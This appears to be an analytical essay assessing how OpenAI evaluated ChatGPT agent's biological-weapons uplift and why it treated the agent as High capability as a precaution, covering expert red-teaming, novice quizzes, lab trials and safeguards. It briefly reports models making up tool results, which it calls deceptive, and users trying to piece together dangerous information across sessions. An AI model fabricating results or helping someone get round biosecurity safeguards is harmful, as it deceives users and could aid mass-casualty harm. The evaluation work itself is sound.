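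The experts thought the agent could substantially help graduate students and researchers from other disciplines who already had laboratory experience and judgment, potentially turning days of research into minutes. Less experienced users, such as an undergraduate who knows some biology, would still need practical skill and the ability to tell good advice from bad. The agent got some details wrong, which could set back even a semi-experienced person by months and cost thousands of dollars.

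A simple calculation suggests why the user's experience matters so much. Suppose the agent saves its user three days with each answer, and each serious error the user misses sets them back three months. The user then loses time overall if more than about one answer in thirty contains an error they miss. Someone who can spot most of the errors keeps the saved days and avoids most of the lost months, while a beginner who can't spot them may end up slower than without the agent. OpenAI doesn't report how often the experts found serious errors, so outsiders can't work out whether the agent would save time overall.

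A delay of months would also not stop someone willing to accept it. The experts thought the real threat was a resourceful, persistent novice, who fits OpenAI's definition of High much better than the average beginner does.

The people who would gain most don't fit OpenAI's levels very well. A graduate student with several years of laboratory experience is no longer a novice, so High doesn't apply. Critical doesn't apply either if the student wants help only with a known pathogen.

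This exercise has the usual weaknesses of a survey. The seven experts knew which product they were using, there was no control group, and the experts were guessing how much the product would help people much less skilled than themselves. Specialists can overestimate that help if they forget how many small things a beginner doesn't know, or underestimate it if they overestimate how much of their own training was necessary.

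### Designing new threats

Experts at Signature Science, who had tried to devise new biological threats with deep research, tried again with a version of the agent without safety training. They found that it could effectively bring together the published literature on modifying and creating new threats, but they found no significant help, beyond existing resources, in designing a threat that was new, feasible and dangerous. None of their attempts reached the Critical level.

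For deep research, OpenAI gave the number of scenarios and ruled out both high and critical. In July it gave no number and ruled out only Critical. It probably left out High because the April framework puts help with new threats under Critical, making that the relevant level for this exercise, though the omission could also mean that some attempts reached High. Without the number of attempts, it's impossible to say how much the absence of a Critical result should reassure anyone.

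### A better researcher with much the same knowledge

These results make sense if the agent had roughly the same knowledge as o3 but was better at research. It belongs to the same model family as o3 and inherited the abilities of deep research, which OpenAI trained to search many websites and combine what it found.

This would explain why the agent gained nothing on the hard virology questions and did better on the World-Class Biology ones. VCT's questions were meant to have answers that nobody could find online, so better searching is of limited use. SecureBio chose its ten World-Class Biology questions because the answers were in the literature, for anyone who knew which papers to open. The ProtocolQA result fits this explanation less well, because it suggests that the agent also improved somewhat at troubleshooting, though not enough to match the median expert.

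The agent did worse than o3 with browsing on SimpleQA, a test of about four thousand short factual questions. It answered 91.4% correctly, compared with 95.4% for o3, and gave wrong answers 7.9% of the time, compared with 4.6%. OpenAI attributes part of this to its own answer key, because the agent sometimes researched a question so thoroughly that it found possible errors in the sources OpenAI had relied on, such as Wikipedia. A model that already finds most simple facts also has little room to improve on them. The agent's advantage over o3 was in obscure material and questions that require several sources.

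The agent's ability to combine steps is even harder to measure with short questions. If errors at different steps are independent and nobody corrects them, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes a six-step job without an error about 26% of the time. At 90% per step, the figure is 53%. A modest difference on single questions can therefore double the success rate on a long job. This also explains how the agent could impress specialists with individual answers and still make mistakes that delay someone's work by months.

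Wallace and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's earlier work had shown that browsing "substantially" improved its biology results. The deep research scores hardly support this claim, since browsing changed most of them by one to four points. SecureBio's findings are better evidence for it, but they come from ten questions and the impressions of experts who knew they were using a new product and may have expected it to be better.

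OpenAI's large question sets gave fairly precise scores, but they tested abilities that the agent largely shared with o3. The evidence on the abilities that set it apart came from ten questions, a few tasks and several dozen hours of expert use. The stable scores therefore don't show that the agent was no more dangerous than o3, and four correct answers are too few to measure how much more dangerous it was. OpenAI's decision to treat the agent as High without definitive evidence has to be judged with these limits in mind.

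### Hacking and AI research

Outside biology, the agent barely improved on o3, and OpenAI placed it below High in both cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI development. With 12 attempts at each hacking challenge and no browsing, it did slightly better than o3 and o4-mini at college level and slightly worse at the other two levels. Like those two models, it couldn't complete an attack on either of two simulated networks alone or with hints, although all three usually succeeded when OpenAI gave them part of the solution code. The agent showed no improvement over earlier models on machine-learning interview questions, software repairs or reproducing AI research papers. Browsing didn't help with the papers, even though their code was online. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August update*, from 2026, treats both models it covers as High in cybersecurity and biology, but still not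 in AI self-improvement.

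## The quiz experiment with non-biologists

Besides asking experts for their opinions, OpenAI tried to measure how much ChatGPT agent helps novices. It had non-specialists answer one written quiz with the agent and another without it. The agent made no large difference to their scores. OpenAI later cited the experiment as evidence that novices gained no significant uplift, but that claim needs several qualifications.

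### The design

OpenAI ran the experiment in two waves. The first was a trial run with experienced red teamers (people who probe a product for ways to misuse it) who had no background in biosafety. For the second, a vendor recruited contractors with a background in science, engineering or mathematics, but not in biology. Everyone spent at least a day getting used to the agent and then took two 60-minute quizzes, each about a different biological threat. They had ChatGPT agent for one quiz, and search engines and other resources but no language model for the other. Each quiz asked for 10 to 15 long written answers, and OpenAI gave partial credit for how specific and complete they were.

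These are the average scores, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Quiz | Without ChatGPT agent | With ChatGPT agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) | +5.8 points |
| B | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) | −0.9 points |

The group sizes suggest that 48 people took quiz A with the agent and quiz B without it. Another 38 apparently did the reverse, and five of them have no score for quiz B. OpenAI doesn't say whether it assigned people at random, whether the table includes the first wave, or which quiz people took first. If everyone started without the agent, practice may have raised the scores with the agent, or tiredness may have lowered them.

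### The size of the effect

Researchers often express a difference between two groups as Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. OpenAI doesn't publish the standard deviations, but the confidence intervals give them away. The half-width of a 95% interval is about 1.96 × SD / √*n*, so for quiz A:

- Without the agent: SD ≈ 4.3 × √38 / 1.96 ≈ 13.5
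- With the agent: SD ≈ 7.9 × √48 / 1.96 ≈ 27.9
- Pooled: SD ≈ √[(37 × 13.5² + 47 × 27.9²) / 84] ≈ 22.7
- Effect: *d* ≈ 5.8 / 22.7 ≈ 0.26

The same steps for quiz B give standard deviations of 26.2 and 28.4, a pooled value of 27.1, and *d* ≈ −0.9 / 27.1 ≈ −0.03.

The difference on quiz A is 5.8 ± 9.0 percentage points, or about −3 to +15. The margin of 9.0 comes from combining the two half-widths, √(4.3² + 7.9²) ≈ 9.0. For quiz B, the range is about −13 to +11. Both calculations assume that the groups are independent, which is reasonable within one quiz because presumably nobody took the same quiz twice.

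Averaging the two quizzes gives a gain of about 2.5 points, with a range of roughly −5 to +10 if the four groups are treated as independent. They weren't independent, because most people appear once in each column. OpenAI could have compared each person's two scores, which would probably have given a more precise answer.

On quiz A, individual scores varied about twice as much with the agent as without it. The agent may have helped some people a great deal and held others back, or the 38 people without it may have happened to be unusually alike. Quiz B shows no such pattern, so the difference on quiz A doesn't support a strong conclusion. Still, an average can hide a few people who gained a lot, and those few matter most for misuse. OpenAI didn't publish the distribution of scores.

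### What the test rules out

OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, which it set at *d* = 0.6, although Cohen's rule of thumb treats 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. On quiz A, an effect of 0.6 would be a gain of almost 14 points, or about 30% over the score of the group without the agent.

OpenAI then ran a one-sided test of whether the effect exceeded 0.6. The p-value in this test is the chance of a result at least as high as the one observed if the true effect were exactly 0.6, so only a low p-value would be evidence of an effect above 0.6. OpenAI got p-values of 0.95 for quiz A and 0.99 for quiz B, and concluded that the agent did not have a large effect.

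Failing this test is little reassurance by itself. If the agent's true effect were exactly 0.6, the test would still fail 95% of the time at the usual 5% level. With groups this small, the true effect would have to be above 1.1, or about 25 points on quiz A, for the test to detect it 80% of the time.

But p-values so close to 1 are fairly good evidence against a large effect. If the true effect were at least 0.6, results as low as OpenAI's would occur at most 5% of the time on quiz A and at most 1% of the time on quiz B, so the quiz A result only just meets the conventional standard. Recalculating from the table gives p-values of about 0.94 for quiz A and 0.997 for quiz B, close enough to OpenAI's to suggest that it used much the same method.

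A small or moderate effect remains possible. The 95% range for *d* is about −0.2 to 0.7 on quiz A and −0.5 to 0.4 on quiz B. If the agent's true effect were 0.3, a quiz with this many people would have only about a 40% chance of detecting it, even with a one-sided test.

OpenAI's framework doesn't tie its High level to a test score, so it can't be used to determine whether an effect of 0.3 would matter. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* that controlled studies are hard to interpret unless the researchers have specified the threshold in advance. They also write that OpenAI's internal evaluations had no control groups or predefined statistical thresholds. The quiz experiment had both, but its threshold looks more like the smallest effect the sample could detect than a level at which help becomes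 dangerous.

### A product with its safeguards on

Participants used a pre-launch version of the product. OpenAI says the version it gave other red teamers included safety training and early forms of the filters planned for launch, and the quiz takers presumably had a similar one. Their scores therefore depended on both what the agent could provide and what its safeguards allowed. The agent may have had little to add to a search engine, or it may have had a lot to add but refused to share it, leaving participants less time to use the search engine. The table is consistent with either explanation, and OpenAI doesn't report how often the agent refused.

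A third group using the helpful-only version would have separated the effect of the safeguards from the capability of the underlying model. OpenAI may have had good reasons to keep that version from a vendor's contractors. Without that group, the experiment provides evidence about the protected product but very little about whether the underlying model had High capability, so OpenAI is right to list it among its tests of safeguards.

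The one-hour time limit also constrained the experiment. With 10 to 15 questions, people had four to six minutes for each, about as long as the quickest deep research job takes. They could have put several questions into one request, but they had little time to let the agent do what it was best at, which was reading many sources slowly. The quiz also left no time for the persistence that had worried the seven experts. OpenAI's threat analysis assumes that an attacker would need weeks or months with the model.

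### The claim of no significant uplift

OpenAI cited the quiz experiment again when it explained why the remaining risk was acceptable. One concern was that users might collect dangerous information gradually, by asking for more and more detail or by combining harmless-looking answers from separate sessions. OpenAI considered this risk low because "novices were unable to gain significant uplift" in the experiment.

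This is true if "significant" has its statistical meaning, because neither difference is distinguishable from zero. But most readers will take it to mean "important", and the experiment doesn't rule out an important gain, since the data for quiz A are compatible with one of almost 15 points. It's also the wrong experiment for this risk, because two one-hour quizzes, only one of them with the agent, can't show what a patient user might piece together over many sessions. OpenAI's description of the experiment itself is more modest and about right. It says that such exercises are an imperfect proxy for real conditions and provide "some additional reassurance".

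### A trial in a real laboratory

Even a perfect quiz score would not show that a person could do the work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested practical skill in a randomised trial in summer 2025. They recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They gave 77 of them access to language models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone.

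The participants worked on their own for eight weeks, four hours a day, in a laboratory in Massachusetts. Their five separate tasks together simulated building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that doesn't cause disease. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how. The AI models included o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, all without safety classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous exchanges. This makes the trial a better guide than OpenAI's quizzes to what the models themselves could contribute. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI launched three weeks after the trial began, isn't on the list of models.

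Half of the participants came from biological fields, so this group probably fits OpenAI's definition of a novice better than contractors from outside biology do.

The main measure was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial is compatible with language models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

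The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. They calculate that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Their other results point to a modest benefit. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, reports that the group with language models did better on four of the five tasks. The biggest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with the models and 55% without. That gap was statistically significant among people who attended nearly every session, but the researchers did not correct for testing several tasks. After seeing the data, they pooled all five tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as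 likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with the models also got further through the tasks they didn't finish.

Several things may explain why models that beat virologists on written questions didn't help more. In the task that required assembling DNA, the models often suggested the wrong sequences or materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching. Many people may also have used the models badly, since 40% never uploaded an image. But those who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

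### How specialists read the trial

The result surprised people who study these risks. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to forecast it. The median forecast was a 27% success rate with language models and 12% without. Virologists were furthest off, forecasting 40% with models and 30% without.

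Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again, this time knowing the trial's result. Their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. I think this small change is sensible, given that the trial had nine successes in total.

Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, discussed its limits in a post for METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models. The trial measured what people could do with the models while still learning to use them, so it may underestimate what more practised users would achieve. He still thought it pointed to a lower risk than most experts had inferred from the models' test scores. He noted that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. He proposed running such trials about twice a year, which need not be prohibitively expensive. This one cost $1.9 million, less than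 one well-known set of biology test questions.

### Written tasks with more time

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), published in the same month, found a much larger effect on written and computer tasks. Novices had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks and a choice of several models, including Gemini Deep Research, which they could use once an hour. With the models, novices were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests that allowed the comparison, they also outperformed experts who had no AI. The models alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were probably not using them as effectively as they could.

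This study has weaknesses too. Only ten people did the multiple-choice and short written tasks, and they alternated between working with and without the models instead of being assigned at random. A few found some of the published test questions online.

*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, discusses the two studies together and describes them as the most rigorous attempts so far to assess the risk empirically. A later review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), also discusses them together and suggests that language models may help novices much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

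If that is right, OpenAI's written quizzes should have shown a sizeable gain. Perhaps refusals or the one-hour limit held the scores down. Almost 90% of the participants in Zhang and colleagues' study reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, but they were using models such as o3, which OpenAI had rated below High. The agent's protections may have worked better. The two studies also used different questions and marking, so the comparison is inconclusive.

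Later trials have also had mixed results. Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon at the time, had non-experts write attack plans with a model or with public tools alone. Specialists then graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. Some participants used the model from the start, while others used it to improve a plan they had already written. The specialists sometimes rated the model-assisted instructions as highly as an expert's, but the study confirmed a material gain only for radiological weapons, not for biological ones.

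Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that compared how well Beam and a rival model, Kimi K3, helped a novice plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Reflection writes that, given the small sample and an extreme result, it can only conclude that neither model offers material uplift. That conclusion doesn't follow, because those limitations leave the question open, as they do for the quizzes. The trial also involved no laboratory work, though Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

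## Why ChatGPT agent was treated as High capability without proof

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025, it treated the agent as High capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no proof that the agent could help a novice make a biological weapon. This was the first OpenAI product to carry that label. OpenAI based the decision on a claim about how abilities build up from one model to the next and a judgment that too much caution would do less damage than too little.

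### The warning of June 2025

A month earlier, on 18 June, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) announced that the company expected upcoming models to reach High in biology, and that o3 remained below that level. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* that he expected some of o3's successors to reach High. He was worried about people copying threats that experts already knew well, and didn't think the world had yet reached the point of creating entirely new ones.

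In the June post, OpenAI also explains why it didn't wait for proof. Its assessments depend on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon, and can't definitively predict misuse. OpenAI considered it unacceptable to wait for an attack before deciding how strong the safeguards should be. It promised to hold back any High capability model until it was confident it had dealt with the risks, even if this meant delaying a release, limiting who could use the model or turning off features.

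OpenAI released ChatGPT agent 29 days after publicly predicting that o3's successors would reach High capability. Given that prediction, the company would have struggled to explain why a stronger research product didn't get the label.

### How small gains add up

OpenAI's argument takes up only a few sentences of the agent's system card. It leaves two steps unstated, the fourth and fifth below. Written out in full, it goes like this:

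1. Earlier models were already on the cusp of High.
2. ChatGPT agent is somewhat more capable than they were.
3. Gains that look minor one at a time can together carry a model over the threshold.
4. Nobody can measure exactly where the threshold lies.
5. Leaving a dangerous model unprotected is much worse than protecting a harmless one.
6. So OpenAI should switch on the High safeguards before anyone has shown that a model crossed the threshold.

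Adding up the gains across releases helps a company notice increases that it would miss if it only checked whether each new model was clearly more dangerous than the last. Suppose a test can only detect differences of five points or more, and each new model gains three. No single comparison will show a clear difference, but after four releases the total gain is 12 points.

OpenAI's framework made this mistake possible. Under one of its footnotes, a model that OpenAI fine-tunes from one below High ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe its capability has increased significantly. A long series of small capability increases could therefore pass without additional safety measures.

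The argument is weaker where it depends on evidence. OpenAI never defined "on the cusp" with a score, so nobody outside the company can tell how much more capability was needed to reach the threshold. The agent improved over o3 on ten literature questions and in experts' impressions, but most of the larger question sets showed little change. Gains also add up only if they bear on the same task, and better searching doesn't help much if the remaining obstacle is a novice's lack of manual skill. At most, the argument shows that the agent may have crossed the threshold.

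That can be enough to justify the safeguards. Let *p* be the probability that the model is over the threshold, *H* the harm that the safeguards would prevent if it is, and *C* the burden of the safeguards, including unhelpful answers to honest biologists. The safeguards are worthwhile if *pH* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*H*. If *H* is 50 times *C*, a probability above 2% is enough. OpenAI published no estimates of these quantities, but a high ratio of *H* to *C* is plausible because the harm could include thousands of casualties. However, if *H* is large enough, this reasoning justifies the label for almost any model, so OpenAI needs some evidence that *p* isn't negligible. Most of its evidence is that earlier models were close to the threshold.

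### What the label obliged OpenAI to do

When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews a model's test results under the framework, it can find that the model crossed a threshold, find that it did not, or ask for deeper research. Treating a model as if it had crossed is not one of these options. But OpenAI had also committed to start work on safeguards whenever a system looks likely to cross a threshold, even without a formal finding. It went further with the agent, which the group recommended treating as High, and put the safeguards in place before launch.

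When OpenAI treats a model as High capability, the two main requirements are safeguards against misuse that meet its High standard before release, and security controls of the same standard to protect the model from theft. OpenAI must also write an internal report on the ways severe harm could occur, which safeguard addresses each one, how well the safeguards work and what risk remains. It must publish information about the safeguards as well.

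When a model is High in any category, the framework also calls for a report on safeguards against a misaligned model, meaning one that causes harm on its own without a malicious user. The agent's public card discusses misuse at length but includes no such report. It also describes security measures but doesn't state that they meet the High standard.

A High label doesn't prevent a release. In April 2025, OpenAI ended its old framework's rule, which Fortune (2025) described as a promise not to release anything above medium risk. This probably made it easier to apply the label without proof.

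In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models' limitations had so far given it confidence that they were safe to deploy, and that even without safeguards, its most advanced models couldn't pose severe biological risks. Once it treated ChatGPT agent as High capability, it could no longer say this about that product. From then on, OpenAI's case for releasing its most capable research product depended on refusals, filters and account bans working as intended.

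### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Reports about the label blurred three different claims:

- ChatGPT agent is dangerous, because it can meaningfully help a novice create a biological threat.
- ChatGPT agent may be dangerous, because some evidence points that way.
- Nobody can rule out that ChatGPT agent is dangerous, because the tests are too weak.

To show that the agent is dangerous, OpenAI would need something like a trial in which novices succeed with its help and fail without it. A few worrying test results and expert opinions are enough to show that it may be dangerous. The claim that nobody can rule the danger out requires no evidence of danger. It is true of any powerful model that nobody has tested, and it is easier to make when the tests are poor.

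OpenAI said that the agent might be dangerous. It said it had no definitive evidence of this, but suspected it because the agent improved on models that were already close to High capability. Two months earlier, when Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4, it claimed only that the model might be dangerous.

*OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development* (Nolan, 2025), published by Fortune the day after the launch, mixes up all three versions of the agent's danger. In the headline, OpenAI warns of an ability that it had not claimed to have found. The summary below it is more careful, reporting that the agent "could also potentially help novices". The article then explains that High means the model "can provide meaningful assistance" to them. Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, acknowledges only further down that the company lacks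 definitive evidence, and Boaz Barak, a member of its technical staff, admits there that OpenAI "can't say for sure". A reader who stops after the second paragraph will think OpenAI had established the danger.

OpenAI's terminology makes it easy to confuse treating a model as High with finding that it is High. OpenAI defines High by what a model can do, but it can treat a model as High, and apply the safeguards, without establishing that the model has that capability. Barak also told the public that "the risk is very real", which is compatible with the harm being unproven, but few readers will make that distinction.

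Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk of aiding bioweapons development*, also misreported the June warning. Nolan wrote that OpenAI expected some models to reach its highest risk tier, which is Critical, but OpenAI had predicted High. Nolan also described the people the models might help as having no scientific background, whereas OpenAI's definition of a novice requires basic relevant training.

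### Praise, and doubts about the tests

Nikki Teran of NTI, a nonprofit concerned with nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards* for classifying the agent as High without definitive evidence. She considers such precaution essential for new technologies because there is often little time to set up effective governance. She also credited OpenAI with publishing a detailed card and bringing in outside testers, and hoped that other developers would do the same. She described the label more accurately than Fortune did, writing that OpenAI saw a risk that the agent could help novices.

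This is a good defence of acting early, but it can't show that the action was sufficient. Teran herself asked how hard the safeguards would be to get around, how OpenAI would vet researchers who wanted fuller access, and how quickly it could stop a malicious user. But she was too generous in presenting it as a discovery that making a weapon would take weeks or months of work with the AI, which would give OpenAI time to notice. In the agent's card, that estimate comes from a threat model, which OpenAI acknowledges is sensitive to assumptions about attackers' motives, resources and effort.

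A month before the launch, Anthropic's decision had prompted Epoch AI to examine the biological tests of eight AI companies and ask a more basic question, whether such tests measure the risk of weapons at all. Epoch AI argued that a low score is a good sign but a high score is ambiguous, because written questions leave out most of what makes the work difficult in practice. Sceptics point to physical skills that people can only learn by doing, and to well-equipped laboratories, which are expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. Epoch AI thought the sceptics had a point but may overstate it, since virologists don't seem to rank hands-on skill far above the other obstacles, and many people already have access to suitable laboratories.

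Epoch AI still found Anthropic's precautions "largely justified". The tests were weak evidence that amateurs could make weapons with AI, but they left the possibility open. OpenAI could make the same defence, but if the tests are weak evidence about weapons risk, they are also weak evidence that earlier models were near the threshold. OpenAI's position is still coherent, because tests can be precise enough to place those models near the threshold but too imprecise to show which side of it the agent is on. However, OpenAI has published no estimate of how imprecise its tests are.

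### Too much, or too late

Some people thought the label exaggerated the danger. Their strongest arguments are that the agent offers information a search engine could also find, that the hard part of making a weapon is physical, and that OpenAI had no controlled experiment showing a benefit to novices. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), which predates the agent, calls for more precise threat models and realistic tests with clear controls, and warns against relying on assessments that lack theoretical validity or rigorous methods. By that standard, OpenAI's evidence in July 2025 was poor. Its one controlled experiment found no large effect, although it tested the product with its safeguards on.

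In posts that Nolan quoted, Barak accepted that models may have offered only searchable information in 2024, but said that this was "definitely not true today", a firmer claim than any OpenAI had published. He argued that materials are less of an obstacle for biological weapons than for nuclear ones, so security depends more on the scarcity of knowledge and laboratory skill, and that without safeguards the agent could narrow the gap in knowledge. His argument is plausible for knowledge, given the large gains that Zhang and colleagues later found on written and computer tasks. It is less convincing for laboratory skill, which barely improved in the trial by Hong and colleagues.

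The sceptics were right that nobody had demonstrated the danger, but this doesn't settle whether OpenAI should have waited for proof. Rigorous trials take months, and the model would have been on sale with weaker protection in the meantime. Epoch AI also notes that companies have a reason to underreport dangerous abilities or test for them too little, because finding them brings extra safety work. OpenAI acted against that incentive by labelling its own product High, which is weak evidence that its staff were worried.

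The criticism that the label came too late is harder to answer. The agent did about as well as o3 on OpenAI's own tests, and o3 improved on deep research, which was already close to the High threshold. Every step of the July argument therefore also applied to o3, yet OpenAI had left it below High. According to Epoch AI, the biology section of o3's system card was much shorter than those for earlier models such as o1, so outsiders had comparatively little information with which to check that decision.

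OpenAI could reply that when capabilities improve gradually, any cutoff looks arbitrary. It could also point to SecureBio's finding that the agent was better than o3 at combining many sources. A more practical explanation for why OpenAI didn't apply the label to o3 in April is that the safeguards weren't ready. In June, OpenAI wrote that it had already put early versions of them on o3 and had used the experience to improve its systems and human review. But a lack of ready safeguards isn't evidence that o3 was safer. If the label depends on when the safeguards are ready, it is a less reliable guide to what the model can do.

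How much the delay mattered depends on how misuse would unfold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 rules, argues that misuse is relatively low-stakes when a company runs the model on its own servers, because small incidents will probably come to light before a large one happens and the company can then withdraw the model. This argument is reasonable for many kinds of crime but less so for biological weapons, where the first visible incident could be an outbreak that continues after the company has shut the model down. The label was probably a few months late, though the early safeguards on o3 make the delay less serious.

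### What could remove a precautionary label

The framework's main text explains how a model reaches High, but not how to remove a High label that OpenAI applied as a precaution. Presumably the Safety Advisory Group could ask for more research and then find that the model had not crossed the threshold. It's hard to say what research would persuade the group, because the definition of High doesn't specify how many novices the model has to help. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* asks whether High means enabling 0.01% of novices or 100%.

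The answer makes an enormous difference to the evidence required. Suppose researchers give *n* novices an unrestricted model and a harmless task that is as difficult as making a weapon, and every one of them fails. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives the number of people needed to exclude a success rate of *p* with 95% confidence:

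*n* ≈ 3 / *p*

Excluding a success rate of 10% takes about 30 participants, excluding 1% takes about 300, and excluding 0.01% takes about 30,000. The trial by Hong and colleagues cost about $12,400 per participant, so at the same price a trial of 30,000 would cost roughly $370 million. If some novices succeeded, the researchers would also need a control group to show whether the model was the reason.

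Even a large trial would leave some uncertainty. Epoch AI notes that a trial overestimates the danger if its task is too easy or if it supplies a laboratory that an attacker would struggle to get. It underestimates the danger if the participants have less time and determination than a real attacker. A reassuring result would also apply only to the methods available at the time, and the company would probably be selling a newer model by the time the result appeared.

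Another way to remove the label would be to show that people do equally well with and without the AI. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, an essay on how to design such tests, treats good performance in both groups as bad news about the world, but also as a sign that adding safeguards to models is probably the wrong way to reduce the risk. OpenAI's definition limits this option because it compares the user with somebody who has the tools of 2021, so the comparison stays the same even if later chatbots make everyone more capable.

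The framework allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards, but not remove the High capability label, if it rigorously confirms that a rival has released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must judge that relaxing the safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to show that they are.

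In practice, a precautionary label is much easier to apply than to remove. This is tolerable while the safeguards inconvenience users little, but once every new flagship model is labeled High, the label no longer distinguishes the more dangerous ones. OpenAI could reduce this problem by stating, when it applies a precautionary label, what results would confirm it or justify removing it, and when it will review the evidence.

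### GPT-5 and the releases of 2026

Three weeks after the agent's launch, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) treated gpt-5-thinking, the version that reasons at length before answering, as High capability in almost the same words, again without definitive evidence.

The wording stayed the same, but gpt-5-thinking had fewer of the weaknesses that had limited its predecessors. OpenAI found that it made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3 on three sets of open-ended factual questions. OpenAI also disabled tools such as the web browser, or made them return errors, to see whether the models would make up results. It rated 61% of o3's responses as deceptive, compared with 11% of gpt-5-thinking's. None of this testing was specific to biology. But wrong details and invented results were among the main reasons to think that a novice would struggle with ChatGPT agent, so the case for a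 High label had probably become stronger.

In 2026, OpenAI treated its GPT-5.6 models as High capability in biology as a precaution, but it found that its biology model GPT-Rosalind-5.5 had met the threshold. That finding supports the June 2025 forecast that OpenAI's models would reach the threshold, though it can't prove that ChatGPT agent had done so a year earlier.

OpenAI has also applied precaution to a different risk and a higher capability level. In August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in a new model, Astra. This claim was weaker than the one about ChatGPT agent, but it had greater consequences because a Critical model needs safeguards during development as well as at release. OpenAI paused some of its work.

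OpenAI may soon change its definition of High capability. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The new version could confirm, replace or abolish the High level in biology. The precautionary label seems more likely to end through a new definition than through a trial that rules out High capability in a model.

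OpenAI no longer gives browsing a separate risk label. In July 2025, it applied the High capability label to the launch of ChatGPT agent, a browsing product. It later applied the label to GPT-5, a model that can browse the web by default in ChatGPT. Its 2026 labels are also for models.

OpenAI did measure some effects of web access separately for GPT-5, such as the rate of factual errors with browsing on and off. These effects can be large. o3 correctly answered 54% of SimpleQA's short factual questions without the web, according to the GPT-5 card, compared with 95% when it could browse.

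Once OpenAI classifies a model as High capability, any capability it gains from web access doesn't change that label unless it raises the model to Critical. A major new browsing feature would need a new assessment if it made OpenAI's existing reports inapplicable, but the framework doesn't require separate biology scores with and without web access.

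## The safeguards the release depended on

A company can defend the safety of an AI product by arguing that the model lacks dangerous abilities, or that the product is safe even if the model has them. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, describes how OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI moved from the first argument to the second between May and August 2025. With ChatGPT agent, OpenAI stopped claiming that the model was unable to give a novice enough help to cause serious harm, and instead claimed that the product's safeguards would prevent it from giving that help.

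The second argument holds only while filters and bans keep working against people who are trying to beat them. A finding that a model is too weak to be dangerous, by contrast, holds until the model changes or someone finds a better way to use it. Keren Gu of OpenAI wrote, in a post quoted in *GPT Agent Is Standing By*, that the company's safeguards had become "an operational requirement". Her colleague Boaz Barak, whom Nolan quoted, thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the agent without them.

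In the agent's system card, OpenAI claims that users can't cause severe harm by the routes it studied. It also claims that if harmful help does reach a user, it will notice and respond before the help leads to severe harm. Its third claim is that security controls lower the risk that someone steals a version of the model that doesn't refuse harmful requests. Nearly all the published figures concern the first claim.

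OpenAI studied misuse by novices, whom its definition of High covers, and by experts who use the agent to create or modify a known threat, whom the definition leaves out. Including experts was sensible because the biologists who tried the agent had thought that people with laboratory experience would gain the most from it.

### The layers

OpenAI sorts biological content into three categories, which Teran describes as a traffic light. Red covers help with weapons that has almost no legitimate use. Yellow covers detailed help with work on organisms that could serve a vaccine researcher or an attacker. Green covers general explanation that wouldn't enable anyone to do the laboratory work.

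As the first layer of safeguards, OpenAI trained the agent to refuse red requests and to answer yellow ones only in general terms.

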